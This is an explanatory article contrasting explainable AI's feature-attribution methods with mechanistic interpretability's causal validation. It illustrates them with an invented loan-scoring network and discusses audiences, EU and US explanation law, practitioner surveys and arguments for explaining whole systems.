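# Feature importance and causal validation: how explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability differ

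## What explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability are

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods that make a model's outputs understandable to people. Its best-known methods score how much each input to a trained model contributed to an output. Mechanistic interpretability (MI) explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In the strict sense of the term, researchers must also have tested those computations by changing them and observing the effect on the output. Both fields exist because nobody writes a neural network's rules. Developers choose its layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets its numerical parameters. A lender using such a network may therefore refuse a loan for reasons that no one has written down.

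### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a function made of many small arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and debt or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and each variable on the list is called an input feature. Units arranged in layers process these numbers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the output. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

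An invented lender's network with two input features and two internal units is small enough to work through by hand. Income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars:

- unit A = max(0, income − debt)
- unit B = max(0, debt − 2)
- score = 2 × A − B

The lender approves any applicant who scores above zero. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, A is 1, B is 1 and the score is 1, so the applicant gets the loan.

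One way to explain the approval is to vary the inputs. If income is 3 instead of 4, the score falls to −1, so the last 10,000 dollars of income added 2 points. If debt is 2 instead of 3, the score rises to 4, so the last 10,000 dollars of debt subtracted 3 points. Feature importance, or feature attribution, assigns each input feature a number like these that measures its contribution to an output.

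Another way to explain the model is to describe its internal parts. Unit A measures the margin of income over debt, and unit B is a penalty for debt above 20,000 dollars. We can use this description to predict the result of an intervention, an experiment that sets an input or an activation to a chosen value. If we set A to zero and leave the applicant's income and debt unchanged, the score should drop to −1, and it does. Testing an explanation by intervening on the parts it mentions is called causal validation. This intervention is an ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average.

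The two explanations also differ in scope. For a second applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, raising income to 2 changes nothing because A stays at zero, even though income affected the first applicant's result. The importance scores are therefore a local explanation, which covers a single output. The account of A and B is a global explanation because it holds for every applicant.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Software around the network picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design to help researchers analyze how transformers work. A transformer turns each token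 into a long list of numbers, a series of layers adds to those lists in turn, and a last step converts the result into probabilities. Some layers consist of attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. The rest consist of ordinary units like A and B. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers of each kind.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who holds a network's weights can calculate every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to the position of a physicist who can see and move every atom but still does not understand the system the atoms make up. They point out that one complete explanation is always available for any output, which is the full trace of the calculation from input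 to output. This trace amounts to a formal proof that the input gives that result, but it is a poor explanation because it is as long as the calculation and does not help with the next input. They want an explanation to compress, meaning that it should be shorter than the facts it covers and let a person work out new cases. The weights of the lender's network are nearly an explanation in this sense, but the weights of a model with billions of them are far from one.

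A post on the software blog Made of Bugs compares a trained model to an unknown binary, a program in machine code whose source code is missing. An engineer can follow its execution step by step without knowing the names or the algorithm that would make sense of the steps. Unlike a neural network, though, a binary once had source code. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", notes in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes straight from an objective to a set of parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

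Researchers cannot check a neural network's behaviour on every possible input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input features, and even a small photograph has thousands of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) lists some ways around this. One is to study the network only near a single input. This is roughly what a saliency map does when it colours each pixel of an image by how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel. Another is to study the parameters, which are a finite description of what the network does on all inputs. Much of the difference between explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability comes from which of these approaches a researcher takes.

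### Where explainable AI came from

As companies began using neural networks in fields such as law and medicine, the people responsible needed to check the networks' decisions and give reasons for them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes explainable AI (XAI) as a direct response to this need. Some researchers built models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees. Others kept the opaque models and built tools to explain their outputs afterwards.

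The two most famous explainable AI tools, LIME and SHAP, explain individual outputs of a trained model. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide an output among the input features. In their general form, both only require running the model, so they work on neural networks, decision forests and any other model.

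Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database and found 2 works on explainable artificial intelligence from 2017 and 22 from 2018, followed by rapid growth. Works on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. A search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only 23 publications for 2024. This is surely an undercount, since much mechanistic interpretability work appears on blogs and forums that such databases do not index.

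### Where mechanistic interpretability came from

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that when Olah first wrote of "mechanistic" interpretability in 2020, machine learning research mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Doubts about saliency maps were growing, and Olah has since confirmed that he chose the word to distinguish his work from them. That work was the Circuits thread, a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI that opened on 10 March 2020 with *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues. *Zoom In* proposed that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. In this literature, a circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a behaviour. For example, Olah and colleagues found units in one image classifier that respond to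 windows, wheels and car bodies, which the network combines to detect cars.

Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. There Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of MI, as the attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn a binary back into readable source code. Their motive was safety, because users and developers kept discovering harmful behaviours in models long after training, and a readable version of the program might expose them earlier. The paper covers only transformers of at most two layers, with the ordinary units left out, and reports much less success with those units.

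Olah later spelled out the analogy. Parameters correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction among the activations to a variable. He therefore thinks that people, who often want interpretability to give a short, simple answer, should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program. This expectation sharply separates his project from LIME and SHAP.

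When MI moved from images to language, researchers in natural language processing had already been examining the insides of language models since about 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the field's main conference had a track for interpretability. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that test whether a model's activations carry certain information, such as a word's part of speech. They also mapped attention, located individual neurons and in many cases intervened on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that although MI was a new departure in computer vision, its work on language directly continued this research.

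The two groups hardly knew each other. Until mid-2023, most MI research circulated on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops, and many MI researchers had come from outside the field because they worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival. This led to misplaced credit. In a popular MI guide, Neel Nanda attributed activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another input, to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers complained publicly that their work was being reinvented, but many then adopted the MI label themselves because it had attracted students and grant money.

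### The usual contrast

Accounts of the two fields tend to draw the line in three places.

| | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation rests on | Importance scores for input features | Causal validation of internal parts |
| What it covers | A single prediction | A behaviour across many inputs |
| Whom it serves | End users | Researchers |

An end user here is someone who works with a model's outputs, or is subject to them, but did not build the model. The row on evidence draws on *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey which argues that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but leave out the computations between input and output. The contrast in coverage comes from *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes XAI as traditionally focused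 on specific predictions and MI as an attempt to understand the model as a whole. It also describes feature attribution as a technique for end users. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) divides explanations by audience into those for non-specialists and those for theorists, and places MI in the second group.

These comparisons describe what researchers in the two fields typically do, and any row could be wrong. There are already reasons for doubt. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count MI as part of XAI, and their taxonomy of XAI includes global explanations as a standard category. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers can run a causal test on an attribution method by ablating the pixels it highlights, and can also apply attribution to a network's internal activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that gradient-based attribution, the technique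 behind the saliency maps that Olah wanted to get away from, is again an ordinary MI tool. On audience, Zhao and colleagues recommend MI partly as a way to build trust in high-stakes uses, where most of the people whose trust is at issue are not researchers.

### What counts as mechanistic

Part of the trouble in testing the contrast is that researchers do not agree on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the word:

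- *Narrow technical:* work that finds causal mechanisms in a network's intermediate activations.
- *Broad technical:* any work that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations.
- *Narrow cultural:* any work that comes out of the MI community.
- *Broad cultural:* any work on interpreting AI, and language models especially.

A paper that trains a probe but makes no intervention is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow technical sense. A paper that runs LIME on a language model is mechanistic in the broad cultural sense but in neither technical sense. Either paper is also mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense if its authors belong to the MI community.

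The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes two criteria for mechanistic interpretability. The analysis must examine the model's internals, such as its intermediate activations, components or learned parameters, and it must make causal claims supported by interventions. By this standard, LIME and SHAP do not qualify, and a probe qualifies only if someone uses its findings to intervene on the model.

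Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter test, with four conditions for an explanation. The explanation must be *model-level*, covering the network and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks tokens or the tools a chatbot can call. It must be *ontic*, built from things that exist in the network. Their counterexample is the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed it. This gives a cause, but the aether does not exist. The explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, giving every step from cause to effect. Saying that a cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten refers to something real but skips the steps. Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

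These definitions disagree about well-known work. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. After "ABABA", they attend to the B that followed an earlier A and raise the probability of another B. Saphra and Wiegreffe give them as a standard example of a mechanism in the narrow technical sense. They add that some researchers now require a complete causal path from input to output, and that induction heads fall short of this because the account leaves out how the model recognises the repetition. A no-gaps condition like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's also suggests that induction heads fall short. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition, but they warn that changing a behaviour by an intervention is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it. Readers therefore cannot know from the label "mechanistic interpretability" alone whether anyone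 ran an intervention or what it established.

### "Feature" and "faithfulness"

The word "feature" causes particular confusion because both literatures use it constantly, usually with different meanings. In XAI a feature is normally an input, like income in the lender's network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls this the traditional meaning. In MI a feature is usually a pattern in the network's activations that researchers take to represent one concept, such as a curve in an image. An "important feature" could be an applicant's age in one paper and a direction across thousands of activations in another.

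The meaning of "feature" in MI is also loose. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining a feature as any property of the input that people can articulate excludes concepts that humans lack. Defining it as any function of the input makes a detector for "car or cat" as good a feature as a detector for cars. Williams and colleagues add that MI researchers sometimes use the word for the pattern inside the network and sometimes for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

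Faithfulness is, broadly, how well an explanation matches what the model does. Feature importance scores should reflect what drove the output. For a circuit, researchers usually ask how well it reproduces the whole model's output when they ablate everything else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, a stricter notion that also requires the intermediate steps to match the model's own activations. In the lender's network, for example, someone could explain unit A by saying that the network takes the larger of income and debt and then subtracts the debt. This gives the same number as unit A for every possible applicant, so the explanation passes any test of outputs alone, but the network never picks out the larger of the two.

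## Deciding who the explanation is for

Suppose the lender's network refuses an applicant with an income of 10,000 dollars and a debt of 30,000. The applicant may ask why, and so may the loan officer, the engineer who maintains the network, an auditor, or a researcher who studies how networks learn. It would help the applicant to know that the network would have approved the loan with an income above 35,000 dollars or a debt below 10,000. The engineer can work that out from the formulas and more likely wants to know whether unit B, the penalty for large debts, makes the lender reject people who would have repaid.

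### Five audiences

The table lists the main audiences by what each must be able to do with an explanation.

| Audience | What they must be able to do | What would help in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Contest the decision, or change their circumstances and apply again | The figures the network used, and the income or debt at which it would have approved the loan |
| Professional who acts on the output | Decide whether to follow the output or overrule it | A list of what the score takes into account, so that the officer can spot relevant facts it leaves out |
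| Developer | Find faults and fix them | The job each unit does, and what happens to the scores when someone changes it |
| Auditor or regulator | Judge whether the system obeys the rules over many cases | Whether equally reliable borrowers from different groups get different scores |
| Researcher | Predict how this network, and perhaps others, will behave | An account of units A and B that survives causal validation |

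Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, divides people differently. He takes six roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues and also illustrates them with a loan system. His list separates the bank teller who types in an applicant's details from the back-office employee who decides, and it adds the past customers whose records went into the training data. It does not include researchers.

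A lack of knowledge hinders each of these people in a different way. A teller who does not know that the system expects dates of birth with the year first will enter them incorrectly. A back-office employee who does not know that an output of 0.794 means high risk cannot act on it, and a regulator who cannot tell whether the system associates foreign birthplaces with risk cannot punish discrimination. Zednik concludes that a system is opaque only relative to a person. He follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant to explaining it. By this definition, the lender's network is transparent to its engineer but opaque to the applicant.

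### What "end user" hides

The term "end user" usually covers both the person affected by a model and the professional who uses it, and authors switch between the two without saying so. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) refers in its abstract to end users affected by the model, but later describes an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which fits a loan officer better than a loan applicant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include both laypeople and experts in fields other than AI.

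The officer sees the score before the decision is final, has the rest of the file and may handle hundreds of similar cases. For the officer, a good explanation shows when the score is likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people the same cases with and without an explanation. The applicant sees one decision, after it has been made, and whatever the lender discloses. Trust in the network doesn't help an applicant it has wrongly refused, and an explanation that persuades the officer to accept the score makes the refusal harder to overturn.

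An applicant may also need different information to contest a decision than to change the outcome. Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm whose method would produce messages like "55% of the decision came from your age." Applicants can't change their age, but a lawyer could use this information to contest the decision.

Importance scores can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change. In the worked example, another 10,000 dollars of income would not change the refused applicant's score, so a method that tests only that increase gives income no importance, even though the applicant would have got the loan with an income above 35,000 dollars.

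### What the law promises the person affected

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions about them. When Zednik wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

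The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she *was* creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought the company should hand over the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

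The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard, but the national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The judges reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR rights to express their point of view and contest it.

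The ruling sets two requirements that are hard to meet together. The words "actually applied" require something like faithfulness, so a plausible explanation that does not match the calculation is not enough. The explanation must also be concise, which rules out the full trace of the calculation and, for a large network, probably most accounts of the mechanism too. A company cannot refuse to explain on grounds of trade secrecy alone. It must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

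The right may cover more than its wording suggests. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the same court ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. So having an employee sign the refusal does not by itself exempt a lender.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people affected by a decision that someone made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, except for fraud detection. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, says that the duty to explain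 falls on the organisation that used the output, here the lender, and not on the model's developer. Much of the explanation therefore concerns matters outside the network, such as the lender's cut-off score and whether anyone read the applicant's file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first condition for a mechanistic explanation is that it cover the network and not the software around it, which excludes most of what the lender has to explain.

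It is less clear when people can use Article 86. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), this year's amendments to the Act kept its general application date of 2 August 2026. The amendments do not explicitly postpone Article 86, so formally it already applies. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains them, delays the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The regulation also exempts systems already in service on that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender might therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. For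 now, the GDPR right is the safer one to rely on.

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons, so telling them they did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, it suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is effectively a feature importance method that uses borderline successful applicants as the reference input, the standard for measuring importance.

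These laws therefore require different explanations of the same refusal. An American lender could tell the applicant that their income was too low and their debt too high. The European court would accept the thresholds of 35,000 and 10,000 dollars, which are more useful to someone planning to reapply. An explanation under Article 86 would also have to include how the lender used the score. None of these laws requires an account of the network's internal parts, although a lender might need one to be sure that its shorter explanation was true.

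### Who used explanations in companies

The idea that XAI serves end users goes back to its early funding. Afroogh and colleagues trace the field's growth to a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2016 with users' trust as its central aim. They also make the usual distinction between explaining decisions to end users and interpreting the model for developers and experts.

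Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that companies used the methods differently. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and they mostly wanted help with debugging, monitoring, regulatory audits and giving customers reasons. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had tried. Feature importance was by far the most common technique, usually as Shapley values, the game-theory scores behind SHAP. Its main users were the engineers and data scientists who had built the models, followed by professionals such as loan officers and content moderators. Of the eight deployments the paper tabulates, five were for engineers, three were for professionals, and none was for the people affected.

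One firm in the study helped lenders explain credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts checked the Shapley values to see whether the model used the factors that a person would use. Decision-makers could also consult the values, and customer support staff could pass them on. Applicants did not see them, though the firm hoped to show them eventually.

The interviewees gave several reasons for this reluctance. Organisations judged explanations by whether they matched the views of their own experts, and often the two disagreed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental pattern in its data. Engineers can use an explanation that reveals such a pattern, but it is awkward to show to a customer. Some explanations also risked leaking private data, and some took too long to compute. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the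 calculation was too slow. When the firm let it finish, it mostly returned the same few very unusual drivers for everyone.

These interviews date from 2019 at the latest, and many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in the field, so they were probably more interested in explanation than most. The interviews are good evidence about how some early adopters worked but poor evidence about companies in 2026. A follow-up paper based on a day-long workshop, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), repeated that explanations were not reaching people outside the companies.

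### What researchers study and what users report

Most recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers keep inventing explanation methods without settling what the explanations are for, so the results rarely influence anybody's work. They use "XAI" for every attempt to explain an already trained model, including mechanistic interpretability.

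They searched the abstracts of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer twenty yes-or-no questions about what each of the 617 papers claimed. By its count, 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined what they meant by explanation and 11% included a user study. Concept-based explanations were the most common topic at 31%, followed by mechanistic interpretability at 19% and feature attribution at 18%, with some papers in more than one group.

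Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22. A check this small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Even at the observed 88%, errors could distort the rarer findings. If the model answered every question wrongly 12% of the time, it would record user studies in 12% of papers even if no paper had one. The real errors cannot be so evenly spread, because the model recorded speech applications in fewer than 1% of papers, and a user study is easy to recognise. It seems safe to conclude that most papers propose methods and few test them on people. This method cannot settle whether MI, at 19%, is really ahead of feature attribution, at 18%.

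The average also hides a rise in MI's share, from 8% at ICML in 2023 to 30% at ICLR in 2025, though the share did not rise at every conference in between. The results depend on which conferences are counted, too. A smaller check of two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language, found user studies in about 19% of papers at each. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are more common in human-computer interaction, which they did not count.

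The other half of the evidence comes from a survey of researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Nine of the 43 respondents had used only models that people can read directly. The main results cover the other 34, who could choose more than one answer to most questions.

| Question | Answers from the 34 respondents |
|---|---|
| Methods used | Feature attribution 70.6%, mechanistic interpretability 11.8% |
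| Intended audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners 61.8%, experts in other fields 50.0%, non-experts 29.4% |
| Goal | Understanding patterns in data 58.8%, enhancing trust 58.8%, debugging 52.9%, regulatory compliance 8.8% |
| How they checked the explanations | Against expert knowledge 44.1%, with a quantitative metric 35.3%, with a user study 11.8% |
| Difficulties | Did not know how to check quality 44.1%, found results hard to understand or explain to end users 44.1% |

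Most respondents still found the methods helpful; 44.1% said they had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately. Respondents often chose a method because it was easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and less often because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

Each of the 34 respondents accounts for about three percentage points. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of users who found results hard to explain could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who like explanations may have been more willing to take part. Of the 34, 24 worked in academia and only six in industry. The compliance figure represents three people and probably reflects who answered more than how banks and insurers use these tools. The question about end users also combined two problems, failing to understand the results and failing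 to explain them to others.

Engineers and data scientists were the main audience in 2019 and are still the most common one in this small survey. Half of the respondents also aimed explanations at experts in other fields. This gives some support to the claim that XAI serves end users if those users are professionals, but much less if they are the people affected by decisions. Three in ten respondents aimed at non-experts, but the survey did not ask whether anyone had used an explanation to challenge a decision.

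### Whether a good explanation depends on who asks

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. It reports that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even when they do not say what. A loan applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may be thinking of a neighbour with the same income whom the lender approved, in which case the answer might be the applicant's debt. An applicant whom the lender approved last year might need to hear about a fall in income.

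People also expect one or two causes, not a complete list. Causes satisfy them more than probabilities do, so a loan applicant learns little from hearing that people with similar debts often default unless the lender explains why. Explaining is also social, and speakers fit what they say to what they think the listener already knows. Miller criticizes XAI researchers for relying mostly on their own sense of a good explanation. He argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help a layperson.

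Zednik adds that different people ask different kinds of question. In his scheme, the teller asks *what* the system does. Applicants, decision-makers and regulators ask *why*, and he thinks they should look for the answer mostly outside the network, in the patterns in the world that it has learned to track. Developers ask *how* it works, and they must look inside it. Heatmaps, which highlight the inputs that mattered, help answer the *what* and *why* questions. To answer *how* questions, researchers can find units that respond to particular things and intervene on them. Bau and colleagues, for example, removed the trees from a network's generated pictures of churches by ablating the units for trees. If Zednik is right, feature attribution and MI mostly answer different people's questions rather than competing to answer the same one.

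In practice, people and methods don't match up so neatly. A heatmap explains an output only if the viewer recognises the highlighted parts. One explanation can also serve several audiences. Zednik cites the probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A heatmap highlighting the clouds would be useful to the commander deciding whether to fire, the crews in the tanks and a war crimes investigator. An auditor may also have to look inside the network. A network that never receives an applicant's birthplace could still combine address, job history and other data into a unit that tracks birthplace, without any individual importance score looking suspicious.

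A mechanistic interpretability researcher can reply that none of this affects whether an explanation is true. Unit B lowers the score whenever debt exceeds 20,000 dollars, and ablating it has the same effect whoever does the experiment. Miller's evidence mainly concerns everyday explanations of particular events, which he distinguishes from scientific explanations of general relationships. People's preference for short causal stories could also mislead them, since such a story about a network may be false.

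This reply is right about truth, but it leaves open which true description to give. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that people usually explain an event by its most immediate causes, because a complete account would be too long. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a network, so they aren't limited to immediate causes, but they still have to simplify. They do so through causal abstraction, which replaces a detailed causal model with a coarser one that remains faithful to it. For example, they can say that the lender's network compares twice the margin of income over debt with the amount of debt above 20,000 dollars, or they can give the more detailed description of its two units and their weights. Both descriptions are accurate, and nothing in the network determines which to use, so researchers must choose according to what they or their readers want to do with it. Many of their experiments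 also depend on a contrast, much like Miller's everyday questions. Activation patching, for instance, shows why a network gave one output instead of another only relative to the second input that the researcher picked.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that an explanation usually has to be faithful to the model to be useful, but that faithfulness is almost never enough. "You would have got the loan if you were younger" can be faithful to a model and still not help someone who wants to reapply. They allow that faithfulness may not matter when a user only needs to know whether to rely on an output. It does matter for a refused applicant in the EU, because the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied.

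Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone. They exempt research on a model's internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding, which can succeed without any user in mind. The exemption depends on the work's purpose, not its label. An MI paper written to discover how networks represent numbers is exempt, but one that offers its circuits as a way to make models safer is not, because its authors expect a developer or auditor to use the result. Elhage and colleagues, in their work on transformers, hoped for that kind of use.

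## Deciding whether to explain one output or a general behaviour

Suppose the lender starts recording how many payments each applicant has missed in the past two years, and retrains its network on three input features instead of two. The invented network now has a third unit:

- unit A = max(0, income − debt)
- unit B = max(0, debt − 2)
- unit C = max(0, missed payments − income)
- score = 2 × A − B − 3 × C

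An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars, a debt of 30,000 and five missed payments scores −2, so the lender refuses the loan. With four missed payments, the score would have been 1 and the lender would have approved the loan. This is a local explanation, and it answers the applicant's question.

In general, the network's penalty for missed payments depends on income. Unit C subtracts 3 points for each missed payment beyond a threshold, which is the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars. Five missed payments therefore take 3 points from this applicant, 12 from someone who earns 10,000 dollars and none from someone who earns 50,000. The applicant cannot learn this general rule from the refusal, but a regulator would probably want to know it.

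### The evidence each explanation needs

Anyone who can run the network can check the local explanation by running it twice, once with five missed payments and once with four. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the result is certain, but it applies only to this applicant.

A claim about arrears in general covers every possible applicant. The lender can test it on past applicants, but this supports the claim only for similar people, and a single exception disproves a rule that is supposed to always hold. The lender can also look inside the network. Unit C is the only path from missed payments to the score, so ablating it must cancel the effect of arrears for everyone. Someone who has found this path needs far fewer test cases but has to show that no other path exists, which is easy with three units and very hard with billions of weights.

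Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a mathematical reason why local explanations can be simpler than global ones. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from it on some inputs, because functions that agree everywhere have the same complexity. A local explanation only has to match the model near one input, so it can be much shorter for the same accuracy.

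The lender's network shows the difference. Near the refused applicant all three units are active, and the score equals exactly 5 × income − 3 × debt − 3 × missed payments + 2, which is simpler than the network. For an applicant with an income of 4, a debt of 1 and no missed payments, this formula gives 19, but the network gives 6. Rao's theorem guarantees that such errors exist somewhere, but not that they are large or affect anyone who will ever apply.

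### Kästner and Crook's case for explaining the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that XAI has relied too heavily on explanations fitted to particular situations. In its usual approach, which they call divide and conquer, researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which someone needs an explanation, and match methods to situations. Kästner and Crook accept that this works for narrow tasks. LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, and counterfactual explanations, which describe the changes that would have reversed a decision, help people who want to apply again after a rejection.

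They then argue that these results together do not explain how the system works. Each method picks up one sort of information, much as an EEG records the brain's electrical activity but not its anatomy. The results also remain unconnected. A lender could explain a thousand refusals one at a time and still have to notice that arrears count more heavily at some incomes than others, and then guess that something like unit C is responsible. Local explanations of every possible input would fully describe the network's behaviour, but nobody can collect them all, and even a full set would not reveal the network's internal parts, because networks with different parts can behave identically.

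Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires an explanation of a system's general behaviour, because developers cannot test it on every input and it may fail on one that nobody tried. Their example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and that highlighting the label as important does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both a picture of a thing and its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system should understand its capacities and limitations and be able to intervene.

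Finally, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers can get such an account by studying trained networks the way biologists study organisms, because training, like evolution, produces specialised parts that no one designed. Biologists break an organism's behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition), match each function to a part (localisation), and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

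Their main case is the work of Olah's group on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car detectors. The researchers generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input. To test whether these neurons were only recognising a few familiar curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the colour or fill. One researcher set the weights of a new network by hand, following the group's account of the circuit, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the group could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

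The hand-built copy is strong evidence, since a wrong account of the circuit would probably not have produced a working copy. But neither example explains a whole system. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, puts InceptionV1 at 5 to 6 million parameters, so the curve circuit is about 1% of it. The CLIP researchers understood only some of the model's neurons, and anyone who had thought of putting a label on an apple could have found the fault without looking inside the model. These cases support the conclusion that understanding part of a network can suggest faults to look for, which is weaker than Kästner and Crook's conclusion.

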